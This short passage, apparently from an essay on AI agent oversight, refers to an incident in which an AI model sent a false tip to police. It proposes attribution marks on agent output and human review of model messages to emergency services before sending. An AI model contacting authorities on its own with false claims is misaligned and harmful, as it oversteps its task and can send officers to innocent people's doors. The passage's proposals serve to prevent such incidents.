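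GovAI calls for more reliable attribution of agents, which would have helped here too. If the tip had carried a mark showing which company's model wrote it, the police could have asked Anthropic about it in July. Anthropic could also use software to detect messages from its models to police forces and other emergency services, and hold them until a person has reviewed them. There should be few enough for someone to read them all. The review would have to happen before a message is sent, because a false tip can send officers to somebody's door within the hour.
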